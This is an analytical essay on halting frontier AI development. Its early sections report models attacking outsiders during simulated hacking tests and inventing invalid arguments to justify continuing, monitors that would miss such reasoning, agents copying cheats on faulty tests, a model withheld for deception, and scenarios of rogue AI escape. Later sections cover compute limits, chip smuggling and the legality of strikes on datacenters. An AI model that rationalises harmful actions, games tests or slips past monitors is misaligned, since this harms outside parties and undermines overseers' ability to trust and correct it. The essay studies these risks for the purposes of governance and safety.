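Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for its actions. For example, it inferred that the developer was a machine because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, so that the attack could continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

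This problem affects monitoring as well as alignment. Developers often use a second AI to check a model's reasoning for bad intentions. In a separate incident at Anthropic, such a monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning already included a justification for it.

Supporters of a halt can argue that training taught these models to give the right answer about harm without teaching them to act on it. Supporters of continued work can point out that Mythos 5 was running without its usual safeguards, and that such incidents seem rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records, carried out after Claude models broke into real systems during other tests. The search found four such incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic's first, narrower search had missed one of the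 four.

The halt side has the stronger argument here. The behavior's rarity is reassuring about today's products, but the replays show a failure in what alignment training is supposed to provide, and models from two companies share it. However, the replays show no sign of a hidden plan against people. Too much eagerness to finish a task may be easier to train away than such a plan, although a much more capable system could do great damage out of eagerness alone.

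### Do newer models behave better?

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common such attacks were. They gave eight models an authorised target and a history of failed attempts, then recorded whether each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
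| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
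| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, which is the best evidence in these results for continuing development. OpenAI's models got worse, going from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% and then 32% for its successors. GPT-5.5's perfect score is also weaker evidence of safety than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 held back mostly when it ran into obstacles, and a more capable model would run into fewer of them.

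Both trends may partly reflect the models' suspicion that the scenarios were not real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt. Anthropic's newer models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, which could have made them cautious, though Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, but AISI says it cannot tell how much of the improvement is due to training and how much to suspicion.

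A rough calculation suggests that training accounts for some of the drop in attacks. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it suspected a test, but otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5. It would have had to suspect a test in 99.5% of its runs for its attack rate to fall to 0.3%. That is possible, particularly if models have suspicions they don't write down, but it is a lot to assume.

The improvement is therefore probably real, but a 0% rate does not prove that the model is safe. If Opus 5.5 had 300 runs without an attack, its true attack rate in such situations could still be as high as 1%. Supporters of a halt can also reasonably argue that the problem with testing gets worse as models improve, because more capable models will be better at recognizing tests.

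### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams, and a model that behaves well alone may behave differently in a group. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The rules required agents to report a faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it.

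When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work. If the record showed a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents where Vaid had planted one cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (about a third) cheated anyway. This matters for any plan to have AI systems supervise each other, because cheating spread even though the reviewer caught nearly every case.

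Vaid also found that warnings reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 did after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, so Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 of its trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

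Supporters of a halt can point out that companies mostly test models one at a time, and so could approve a model that misbehaves in a group. But the case for continuing is stronger on this study's evidence, because Vaid found a fault, its likely cause and several partial remedies without anyone being hurt, and a few easy changes prevented most of the cheating. However, most of the experiments used one small OpenAI model on one kind of task. Vaid also cites another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so Opus 5.5's good record may not hold in other settings.

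### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

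People who favour continued development can take this as a sign that safety tests have real influence over companies' decisions. OpenAI gave up a flagship product that was due within weeks, in a very competitive market. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes act on a bad result.

OpenAI's decision not to sell the newer model is poor evidence that alignment is improving. That model was worse than the older GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI learned this only after training it. Even matching GPT-6 Astra would not have meant much, because that model attacked outsiders in 32% of AISI's scenarios. A decision not to sell a model would also come too late if the model did harm during testing.

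### Letting AI do the alignment research

Many people who expect AI to advance very quickly still hope that safety research can keep up, because AI could do that research too. If AI makes all research ten times as fast, alignment researchers could do ten years of work in one. They could also run thousands of copies of a model at once, each looking for faults in another model or testing a different way to train it.

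MIRI objects that early systems may not be good enough at alignment research, and that any system that is good enough may already be dangerous. Recent results are relevant to both objections.

AI is already good at some of the work, particularly programming. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that AI's help alone makes progress in AI capabilities at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. That figure does not measure how much AI helps with alignment.

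AI is weaker at work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial of six models on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as drafting short research articles. The conclusion was that AI could "not yet" do the staff's jobs.

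A likely reason is that developers can most easily train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked this way. Much of the research that makes AI more capable can be too, since a computer can measure whether a new training method raises a model's scores. The same is true of some alignment research, such as finding an aim that a colleague has hidden in a model. But researchers cannot use a score to check whether their tests would reveal a superintelligence that was hiding its intentions.

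The difference between how much AI speeds up capability research and how much it speeds up alignment research could matter more than the overall speed. Suppose that reliable alignment and the first dangerous system would each take five more years without help from AI. If AI made capability research three times as fast but alignment research only one and a half times as fast, the dangerous system would arrive after 20 months and reliable alignment after 40.

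MIRI's first objection therefore holds for now, at least for the parts of alignment research that need the most judgement. It may not hold for long, since models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score. The second objection is harder to answer, even though a model can do useful research without being able to take over the world and people can check much of its work. In AISI's replays, models reasoned their way to whatever conclusion let them finish the job. A model asked to show that its successor is safe might do the same. In Vaid's experiments, agents also readily copied a shortcut from a teammate.

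Under MIRI's draft, researchers could still use Opus 5.5 for alignment work, which also weakens the plan as an argument against a halt. They would lose the help of better models, but that matters only if current models are not good enough.

### Paul Christiano's warning

Some mainstream researchers have become much more worried. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer alignment training based on human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, according to Forbes Australia. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano also told Patel a takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state.

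Christiano fears that training rewards models for high scores, which is not the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Agents in Vaid's experiments did this in a small way when they wrote code to satisfy a faulty test.

Supporters of continued work cannot dismiss Christiano's forecast as the view of someone who never believed in their methods, though one expert's forecast is not proof and his dates are earlier than most. Lifland and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, and want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano would let development resume once the methods were good enough, whereas Yudkowsky would have people become smarter before they tried to align a superintelligence.

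### Results that would change minds

AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic. If newer Claude models began attacking again once they could no longer recognize a test, supporters of continued work would lose their best recent evidence. They should also worry if METR found that AI progress was four times its historical rate while METR's staff still did not find AI-designed tests useful. Capability research would then be speeding up without the judgement needed to check its results.

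Supporters of a halt should worry less if each new generation of several companies' models misbehaved less in situations the models took to be real, even as their hacking skills improved. They should also worry less if auditors could reliably find a model's hidden aims without seeing its training data, including aims it had learned to conceal.

Yudkowsky would probably answer that success with weaker models doesn't carry over to one that can recognize every test. Researchers could partly answer that objection by predicting, before they train a much more capable model, how often and in what ways it will misbehave. Several correct predictions in a row would give them something like the record of solved problems that MIRI's draft requires before a halt could end.

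## Whether removing datacenters would stop AI progress

Closing a datacenter stops any training there. Whether this stops AI progress depends on how easily developers can continue with other chips, better methods or existing models. In *The Closing Window*, a study for MIRI, Barnett (2026) warns that such developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and that officials may not realise this until after it has happened.

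### The chip supply chain

Chips look like a good point of control because their production depends on a few companies, such as TSMC and ASML. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia-designed chips provided more than 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* finds that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90%, by value, of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. A new chip designer would have to compete with these companies for that memory. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

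The chips are also expensive. An H100 cost $34,000 when Nvidia released it in 2022, so a cluster of 10,000 cost $340 million, excluding the building and electricity. Few organisations can spend that much, and fewer still could do so unnoticed.

The main exception is Huawei. American export controls cut it off from TSMC, so it builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain, which supplied about 6% of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's datacenter at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's own industry is still small, but no halt could cover it without the Chinese government's help.

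Removing datacenters would gain little time if factories kept making chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity companies add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, the chips sold in the next nine months would have about as much computing power as all the chips sold before them. If every existing AI chip were destroyed, companies could regain their present capacity in nine months, or in about two years if they also had to rebuild their largest sites.

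Losing one AI datacenter would matter far less than losing all of them. The largest can draw about one gigawatt, which is about a thirtieth of the total if the world's AI datacenters can draw 30 gigawatts. New chips would replace that capacity in about two weeks. The loss would set the owner back for much longer, but not its rivals. A lasting halt therefore has to cover the sale of new chips, as MIRI's draft treaty does.

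### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, a trend called algorithmic progress. MIRI's draft relies on the common estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year.

At that rate, the computation needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, so in about 4.2 years a run of 10²² FLOP would match a run of 10²⁴ today. MIRI's draft treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and starts monitoring them at 10²². If a halt limited only hardware, then after those 4.2 years someone with the 16 H100s that the draft lets people keep privately could train, in 18 days and without telling anyone, a model as good as the best the treaty had originally allowed.

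That model would not be dangerous by today's standards, since dozens of companies' models have already passed 10²⁴ FLOP. A run at the treaty's ceiling that could match the largest runs of recent years would be more serious. The table shows how long it would take to reach each of these points at several rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | 10²² FLOP matches 10²⁴ after | 10²⁴ FLOP matches Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ after |
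|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 9.0 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress vary too widely for a treaty to be planned around a single number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold, and Barnett cites estimates from three- to sixtyfold. The highest comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong about how fast cheaper models catch up with abilities that a leading model already has. One commenter on the post thought that 16- to 26-fold was a reasonable estimate, if perhaps slightly high, of how much the cost of reaching a benchmark score falls each year, but that it overstated algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with similar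 amounts of computation, and its estimates of how much they improve in a year differ by a factor of 16.

Even the threefold rate may be too high for a world with a hardware limit, because researchers measured it while companies were using more computation every year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Both changes help large training runs much more than small ones, so a developer with only a few chips would benefit less. A hardware limit would also leave researchers with fewer chips for testing new ideas.

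There is also a risk that progress will speed up. Some of it comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. Another jump that large could come without warning, and AI systems that do research could speed up the whole process.

A hardware limit alone might therefore hold for several years, but not for several decades. If governments lowered the ceiling on training compute every year to offset threefold algorithmic progress, after ten years it would be about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could reach in 12 hours. Officials would then have to monitor individual chips, and soon ordinary computers. This difficulty is the best argument for MIRI's restrictions on research, which are otherwise one of the least attractive parts of its plan.

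### Why the price of using AI falls faster

Discussions of AI progress often cite a much higher figure, the 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score that Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

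The formula for algorithmic progress should use the threefold rate, which measures the operations needed to train a model. Using the 13-fold rate would cut the 4.2 years to 1.8, but that rate measures the dollars needed to get answers from a finished model. Training computation and the price of an answer can even move in opposite directions. For example, training a small model for much longer than usual takes more computation but makes each answer cheaper.

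Prices depend on more than algorithms. Chips provide about 30% more computation per dollar each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and companies change their profit margins. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for an ability that nobody else offers. One reader objected that investors may be subsidizing some of the fall, since AI companies can sell at a loss. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall at five- to tenfold and attributes it to algorithms, hardware and market forces.

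The scores come from five tests of mathematics, science and games. Another reader pointed out that real work also involves failed attempts and people checking the results, so its cost probably falls more slowly.

The 13-fold figure matters more once someone has trained a dangerous model. If the price of using it fell that fast, a task that cost $1,000 at first would cost about $6 two years later, and a limit on training would do nothing to prevent that.

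### Training spread over many sites

In distributed training, developers spread the chips for one run over several sites and accept slower connections between them. Barnett reports that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for this. A company with several campuses could then keep training after a government closed one. Under a treaty, people could also train on a combination of clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring.

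Twenty clusters of 16 H100s, with chips worth about $10 million, could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months if the slow connections between them caused no delay. If the connections wasted half of the chips' time, it would take 40 clusters and $20 million. A small company could afford either. But matching Grok 4's training run within a year would take nearly 2,500 such clusters, worth more than $1.2 billion, even with perfect connections. Those clusters probably wouldn't stay secret, because so many people would have to know about them.

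Distributed training makes it fairly easy to exceed MIRI's ceiling on training compute, but it doesn't make it easy to train a frontier model in secret. Better algorithms increase the danger. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the 20 clusters that reach 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model as good as Grok 4 in less than six years.

Barnett suggests that governments could restrict the memory in unmonitored clusters or reduce the number of chips people may keep. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled group might disguise it, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. A lower chip limit would be the simplest rule, but it would bring inspectors into many more university laboratories and small businesses.

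### Chips already sold

For a halt, the number of chips missing from a register matters more than the percentage. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Most of the computing power is in a fairly small number of large datacenters, which should make it easier to register. But if inspectors found 99% of the chips, 200,000 would still be missing. That many H100s on one site could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half hours and match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about ten weeks.

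Smuggled chips are the hardest to find because their buyers have tried not to leave records. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. In *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, Stewart (2026) reports trade data suggesting that smugglers took $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Even a Chinese government that wanted to honour a treaty would have trouble finding all the smuggled chips and convincing American officials that it had.

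Governments could hide chips too. Barnett expects that some might stockpile them if they saw a ban coming, and that armed forces may not want foreign inspectors in datacenters that hold military secrets. But American and Soviet leaders accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust.

Chips normally become outdated for training frontier models quite quickly. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model that developers trained on it. During a halt, a hidden stock of chips would become outdated more slowly, because nobody would be training better models on newer chips. Better algorithms would make the old chips more useful, although some of them would break down.

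Waiting makes the search harder because, at the present rate of growth, the computing power that inspectors would have to locate doubles about every nine months. Barnett recommends that governments start now with two measures that would not stop anyone from training a model today. They would require new chips to confirm their location in order to work, and encourage small customers to rent computing power over the internet instead of buying chips.

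### Models that people have already downloaded

Removing datacenters would not remove the models that people have already copied. Barnett puts the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of the top downloadable models at about one terabyte, which would fit on a portable drive. Thirteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold and run such a model, and MIRI's draft would let anyone keep 16. Smaller models need much less. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best models that run on a single consumer GPU are a year or less behind the frontier.

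A downloaded model does not become more capable by itself, but its owner can train it further or let it reason for longer about each problem. Sixteen H100s would reach the draft's limit on further training, 10²³ FLOP, in about six months, so a patient owner could exceed it in private.

The same difficulty applies to unreleased models. Developers save many copies of a model on many different chips while they train it. If a company trained a dangerous model and then deleted it, Barnett thinks the company might be unable to prove to a foreign government that every copy was gone. Closing the datacenter would not prove this either, because an employee or a thief could already have taken a copy.

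### After AI begins to do AI research

Scher and colleagues wanted governments to stop AI progress before anyone built AI that could automate AI research. Such a system could look for better algorithms without any further training, so limiting training would no longer be enough.

The AI employees' letter of July 2026 and METR's study of Anthropic suggest that this point is now close, although current models still lack the judgement that some of the research requires. MIRI's condition has not clearly failed, but a treaty that took several years to negotiate would probably come too late to meet it.

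Governments would then have to control inference as well as training. Barnett describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as AI research or the design of biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. The second is much less intrusive because nobody has to read what users ask. But it works only if the approved models cannot do the forbidden work, and a model that writes good software for a bank can also write software for training experiments. Inspectors would probably have to examine what people were doing with the strongest current models, including people with a legal duty to keep their work confidential.

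Stewart reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist. People could not review all their work, so other AI systems would have to do most of it, despite evidence that such monitors can miss rule-breaking that a model has justified in its own reasoning.

These controls are more practical while the strongest models run only on servers that their developers or cloud companies control, because governments could then concentrate on a few firms. If downloadable models remain a year or less behind, governments would have at most about a year after the first model that can automate research before anybody could copy a similar one. After that, they would need to inspect clusters of a dozen chips or fewer, which Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult. A halt on all new training would keep downloadable models behind, but only if it began before they caught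 up.

Hardware would still limit automated researchers, because they need chips to test their ideas. Sixteen chips would allow only small experiments, which would miss many of the most valuable improvements if those appear mainly in large training runs. Removing datacenters would therefore probably slow AI research a great deal at first, even if AI did the research. The effect would weaken every year as algorithms improved.

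### The strikes on Amazon's datacenters

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was hit too, though a Georgia Tech researcher thinks it is less clear that Iran targeted that one. These were probably the first deliberate air strikes on commercial datacenters in a war. The Financial Times reported another strike on an Amazon datacenter in Bahrain on 1 April.

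Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the attacks in March forced all three sites offline. Banks, payment services, delivery apps and business software across the region suffered outages. The article, published eight days after the first strikes, does not give the length of the outages or identify services that customers moved to other datacenters. The strikes show that losing a few buildings can disrupt daily life in several countries, but they provide little evidence of how fast companies can recover.

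It is also unclear whether the strikes had any military effect. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site supported American military and intelligence work, and the US military runs Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's servers. But American rules normally require Amazon to keep military data in the United States or on military bases. The Georgia Tech researcher suggests Iran may simply have wanted to punish the Emirates and alarm investors.

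The known disruption affected ordinary cloud services, so it provides little evidence about frontier training. Cloud services can often run from another datacenter if the customer has a copy of the data there. A large training run needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips, and few sites have that many to spare, so a training site would be harder to replace than a bank's payment system. However, a developer who had saved a recent copy of the model elsewhere could resume training from it later and would mainly lose time.

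AI companies released much stronger models in the months after the strikes, which shows that an attack on datacenters can hurt many people without visibly affecting frontier AI development. There is no sign that any of those models depended on the damaged sites, so their release does not prove that training can survive such attacks.

### Shutting down a rogue AI

People sometimes assume that switching off the datacenters would be enough to stop an AI system that escaped human control. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines the most extreme version of this problem. In its scenario, copies of an AI have spread, or soon will spread, around the world, and the AI threatens the survival of the US government or human well-being in general.

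The study considers three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice: setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground, trying to shut down the internet worldwide, and releasing specialised AI programs to compete with the rogue system or remove it. Vermeer concludes that none is likely to be reliable. The nuclear option would do vast damage to civilian infrastructure, and other countries could mistake it for the start of a nuclear war. An internet shutdown would cripple essential services and would probably be incomplete, and the AI would still exist afterwards. The specialised programs are speculative and might themselves escape control.

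Vermeer did not assess local measures such as cutting power to particular datacenters, but described them as likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy. They would be most useful early on. If a dangerous model were running at only one company, closing that company's sites might contain it. Once copies had spread, a shutdown would have to be almost complete. If 13 chips can run one copy, the 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 could in theory run about 1.5 million copies. Turning off 99% of those chips would still leave enough to run about 15,000 copies.

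Vermeer recommends that governments plan with other countries before a crisis, because measures that need cooperation would be impossible to arrange in a few hours. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, also calls for emergency plans. Vermeer's other main conclusion is that prevention matters most, since there may be no remedy. Advocates of a halt can fairly cite this, but Vermeer also lists alignment research as a form of prevention and does not say which form is best.

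### What other users would lose

Most people who would lose service in a shutdown have nothing to do with frontier AI. Banks use AI to detect fraud, and hospitals use it to read scans and write up doctors' notes. Cloud companies may also keep ordinary records and software in the same buildings. If such a site closed without warning, a hospital could lose access to patients' records, test results or appointments. Staff would have to work from paper and phone calls, and the delays in treatment could kill people. A shop that could not take card payments would lose sales, and a worker whose bank was offline might be unable to pay the rent.

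An orderly closure would do far less harm than a sudden closure or an attack, because governments could give hospitals time to move their records, exempt emergency services, and keep some datacenters open for approved uses.

Ordinary chatbots can serve many people with relatively few chips. Suppose a billion people each received 20 replies a day, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP per reply. If the chips worked as efficiently as they do in training, 58,000 H100s would be enough. Real services are less efficient, but even ten times as many chips would be only about 3% of the AI chips shipped by late 2025. A government could therefore close most AI datacenters and still leave people with a basic chatbot. Businesses that rely on agents would lose much more, because an agent may work for hours on a single task.

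Those losses will grow as companies come to depend on agents, and Barnett expects that dependence to make a halt politically harder. The losses would be greatest if rival governments did not trust each other's monitoring. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, each government could disconnect its AI chips and let the other's inspectors confirm that they were off. This halt would be the easiest to verify, but everyone would lose AI services, including hospitals and banks.

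## When a state may use force against a datacenter, and the risk of war

Every datacenter is on some country's territory, so a foreign government that bombs one attacks that country, whoever owns the chips. MIRI's draft treaty would allow this as a last resort, and under MAIM a rival might do it on its own judgement. Either way, the attacker would be subject to the UN Charter's rules on force, which governments wrote in 1945 with invading armies in mind, and might start a war that killed far more people than the strike itself.

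### What the UN Charter allows

The Charter of the United Nations forbids states from using or threatening force against each other, with two main exceptions. A state may defend itself if an armed attack occurs, and the Security Council may authorise force to deal with a threat to international peace. Because the ban covers threats, publicly threatening to bomb a datacenter unless its owner closes it is lawful only if the bombing itself would be lawful.

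Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence can begin. On the strictest reading, a state must wait until it is attacked. Many governments accept a slightly looser rule, which dates back to a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer. British forces destroyed it in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that a state could strike first only if the need was overwhelming and left no time to deliberate. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration claimed a much wider right to act against threats that had not fully formed. The law firm ARROWS, in *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes under International Law*, gives the usual view that a state may pre-empt an imminent attack, but that preventive war against a danger that may appear later has no valid basis in the UN Charter.

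A datacenter doesn't fit these rules well. Training a model isn't an armed attack, and the government that hosts the chips may not intend to hurt anyone. The disaster MIRI fears would be an accident that also killed that government's own citizens. The danger would also be hard to call imminent if the training run had months to go and nobody knew whether it would produce a superintelligence. The draft treaty's self-defence argument is therefore weak, at least against a country that never joined.

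A separate legal doctrine, called necessity, can excuse a state for breaking an obligation when nothing else will avert a grave and imminent peril. In 1967, British aircraft bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that had run aground outside British waters, to burn its oil before it reached the coast. Other governments did not protest. But the tanker was an abandoned wreck at sea, and the standard statement of the rule does not excuse aggression against another country's territory.

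The Security Council has more freedom, because it can respond to a threat without waiting for an attack. In November 1990 it authorised force against Iraq unless Iraqi troops left Kuwait by 15 January. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. If all five supported a halt, they could lawfully approve force against almost any other country, whether or not it had signed the treaty. None of the five would approve a strike on its own soil, so the law provides a way to use force against weaker countries that refuse to halt, but not against the two countries most likely to build a superintelligence.

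Whether a country has joined a treaty still makes some difference, because a treaty binds only its members. Only a member would break a promise by training an enormous model, and it may have agreed in advance that others could disable its chips. It is doubtful that this consent would still count once the government had withdrawn it, since the UN Charter overrides other treaties. The other members would have a much stronger grievance than they would against a non-member, but they probably still wouldn't have a right to bomb the datacenter.

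*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI and cooperate against its dangers. It bases this partly on human rights law and partly on the precautionary principle, under which a government should guard against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. A government could use this argument to defend its own restrictions on AI, and campaigners could take the question to human rights courts. However, the argument does not give any government permission to enforce AI rules with military force.

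Covert sabotage is easier to justify legally. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* notes that most cyber operations fall below the level of a use of force, so the saboteur does not need to claim self-defence, though other limits on interference between states still apply. Many lawyers think the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges was serious enough to count as force, but no government has said so.

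All this assumes that powerful states care about the law. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the United States no longer even pretends to comply, and cites the January 2026 raid on Caracas in which American forces captured Venezuela's president. A weak legal case may not stop a superpower from bombing a datacenter, but it can still drive away the attacker's allies and make it harder to convince other countries that the strike enforced a rule that applies to everyone.

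### Israel's strike on Osirak

Yudkowsky's precedent for striking a country outside the agreement is Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Israeli aircraft destroyed on 7 June 1981. Israel said it acted in self-defense because Iraq, which considered itself at war with Israel, would use the reactor to make material for nuclear bombs. Iraq had not yet started the reactor, and Israel said that bombing it after it started would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. That was a humane reason to strike early, but an Iraqi bomb was still years away.

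Twelve days later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* condemned the attack, held that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international safeguards. The Council's voting record shows that all fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour. The Council imposed no sanctions, so Osirak is a precedent for a strike that the Council unanimously condemned but did little to punish. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, accepts that other countries regard such strikes as aggression, and lists sanctions and all-out war among the risks Israel has to weigh.

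In his March 2023 note, Yudkowsky defended the raid by arguing that without it, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Some historians doubt this because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and Iraq's foreign suppliers would probably have cut off the fuel if it had tried.

Iraqi sources that became available later make the raid look worse. According to Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, it triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower, harder technical route. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. An essay from the Modern War Institute reports that Saddam Hussein had committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money. It suggests that only the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition bombed the site again, may have kept him from succeeding. The political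 scientist Scott Silverstone uses the term "preventive war paradox" for the way an attack can go as planned and still leave the attacker less safe.

The evidence is fairly strong that the raid made Iraq's leaders more determined, though nobody can know what they would have done with a working reactor. Israel had a better result in Syria, where it destroyed a suspected reactor at Deir ez-Zor in 2007. Syria did not retaliate and, as far as anyone knows, did not rebuild. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes may halt a programme only for a while, drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. It also warns that countries with advanced nuclear abilities may respond by trying harder.

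Attackers have also hit programmes that may not have been for weapons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers many that were officially peaceful and under international safeguards, but inspectors can reassure a rival only if the rival believes them.

### From a reactor to a datacenter

Like Iraq's Osirak reactor, a large AI datacenter is expensive and stays in one place, and most countries can't build one without foreign suppliers. A government that depended on smuggled chips might never replace a lost site, just as Syria never replaced its reactor. The United States or China could rebuild, and might do so in secret with more money and fewer scruples, as Iraq did. The developers would also have more left to work with than Iraq's scientists did, because they would probably have saved copies of the model.

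Destroying a datacenter could harm civilians more than destroying Osirak did, because banks and hospitals may rely on it, as the strikes on Amazon's sites showed, while nobody relied on Osirak. The laws of war apply from the first shot, however the fighting began, and allow attacks only on military objectives. A building counts as one if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

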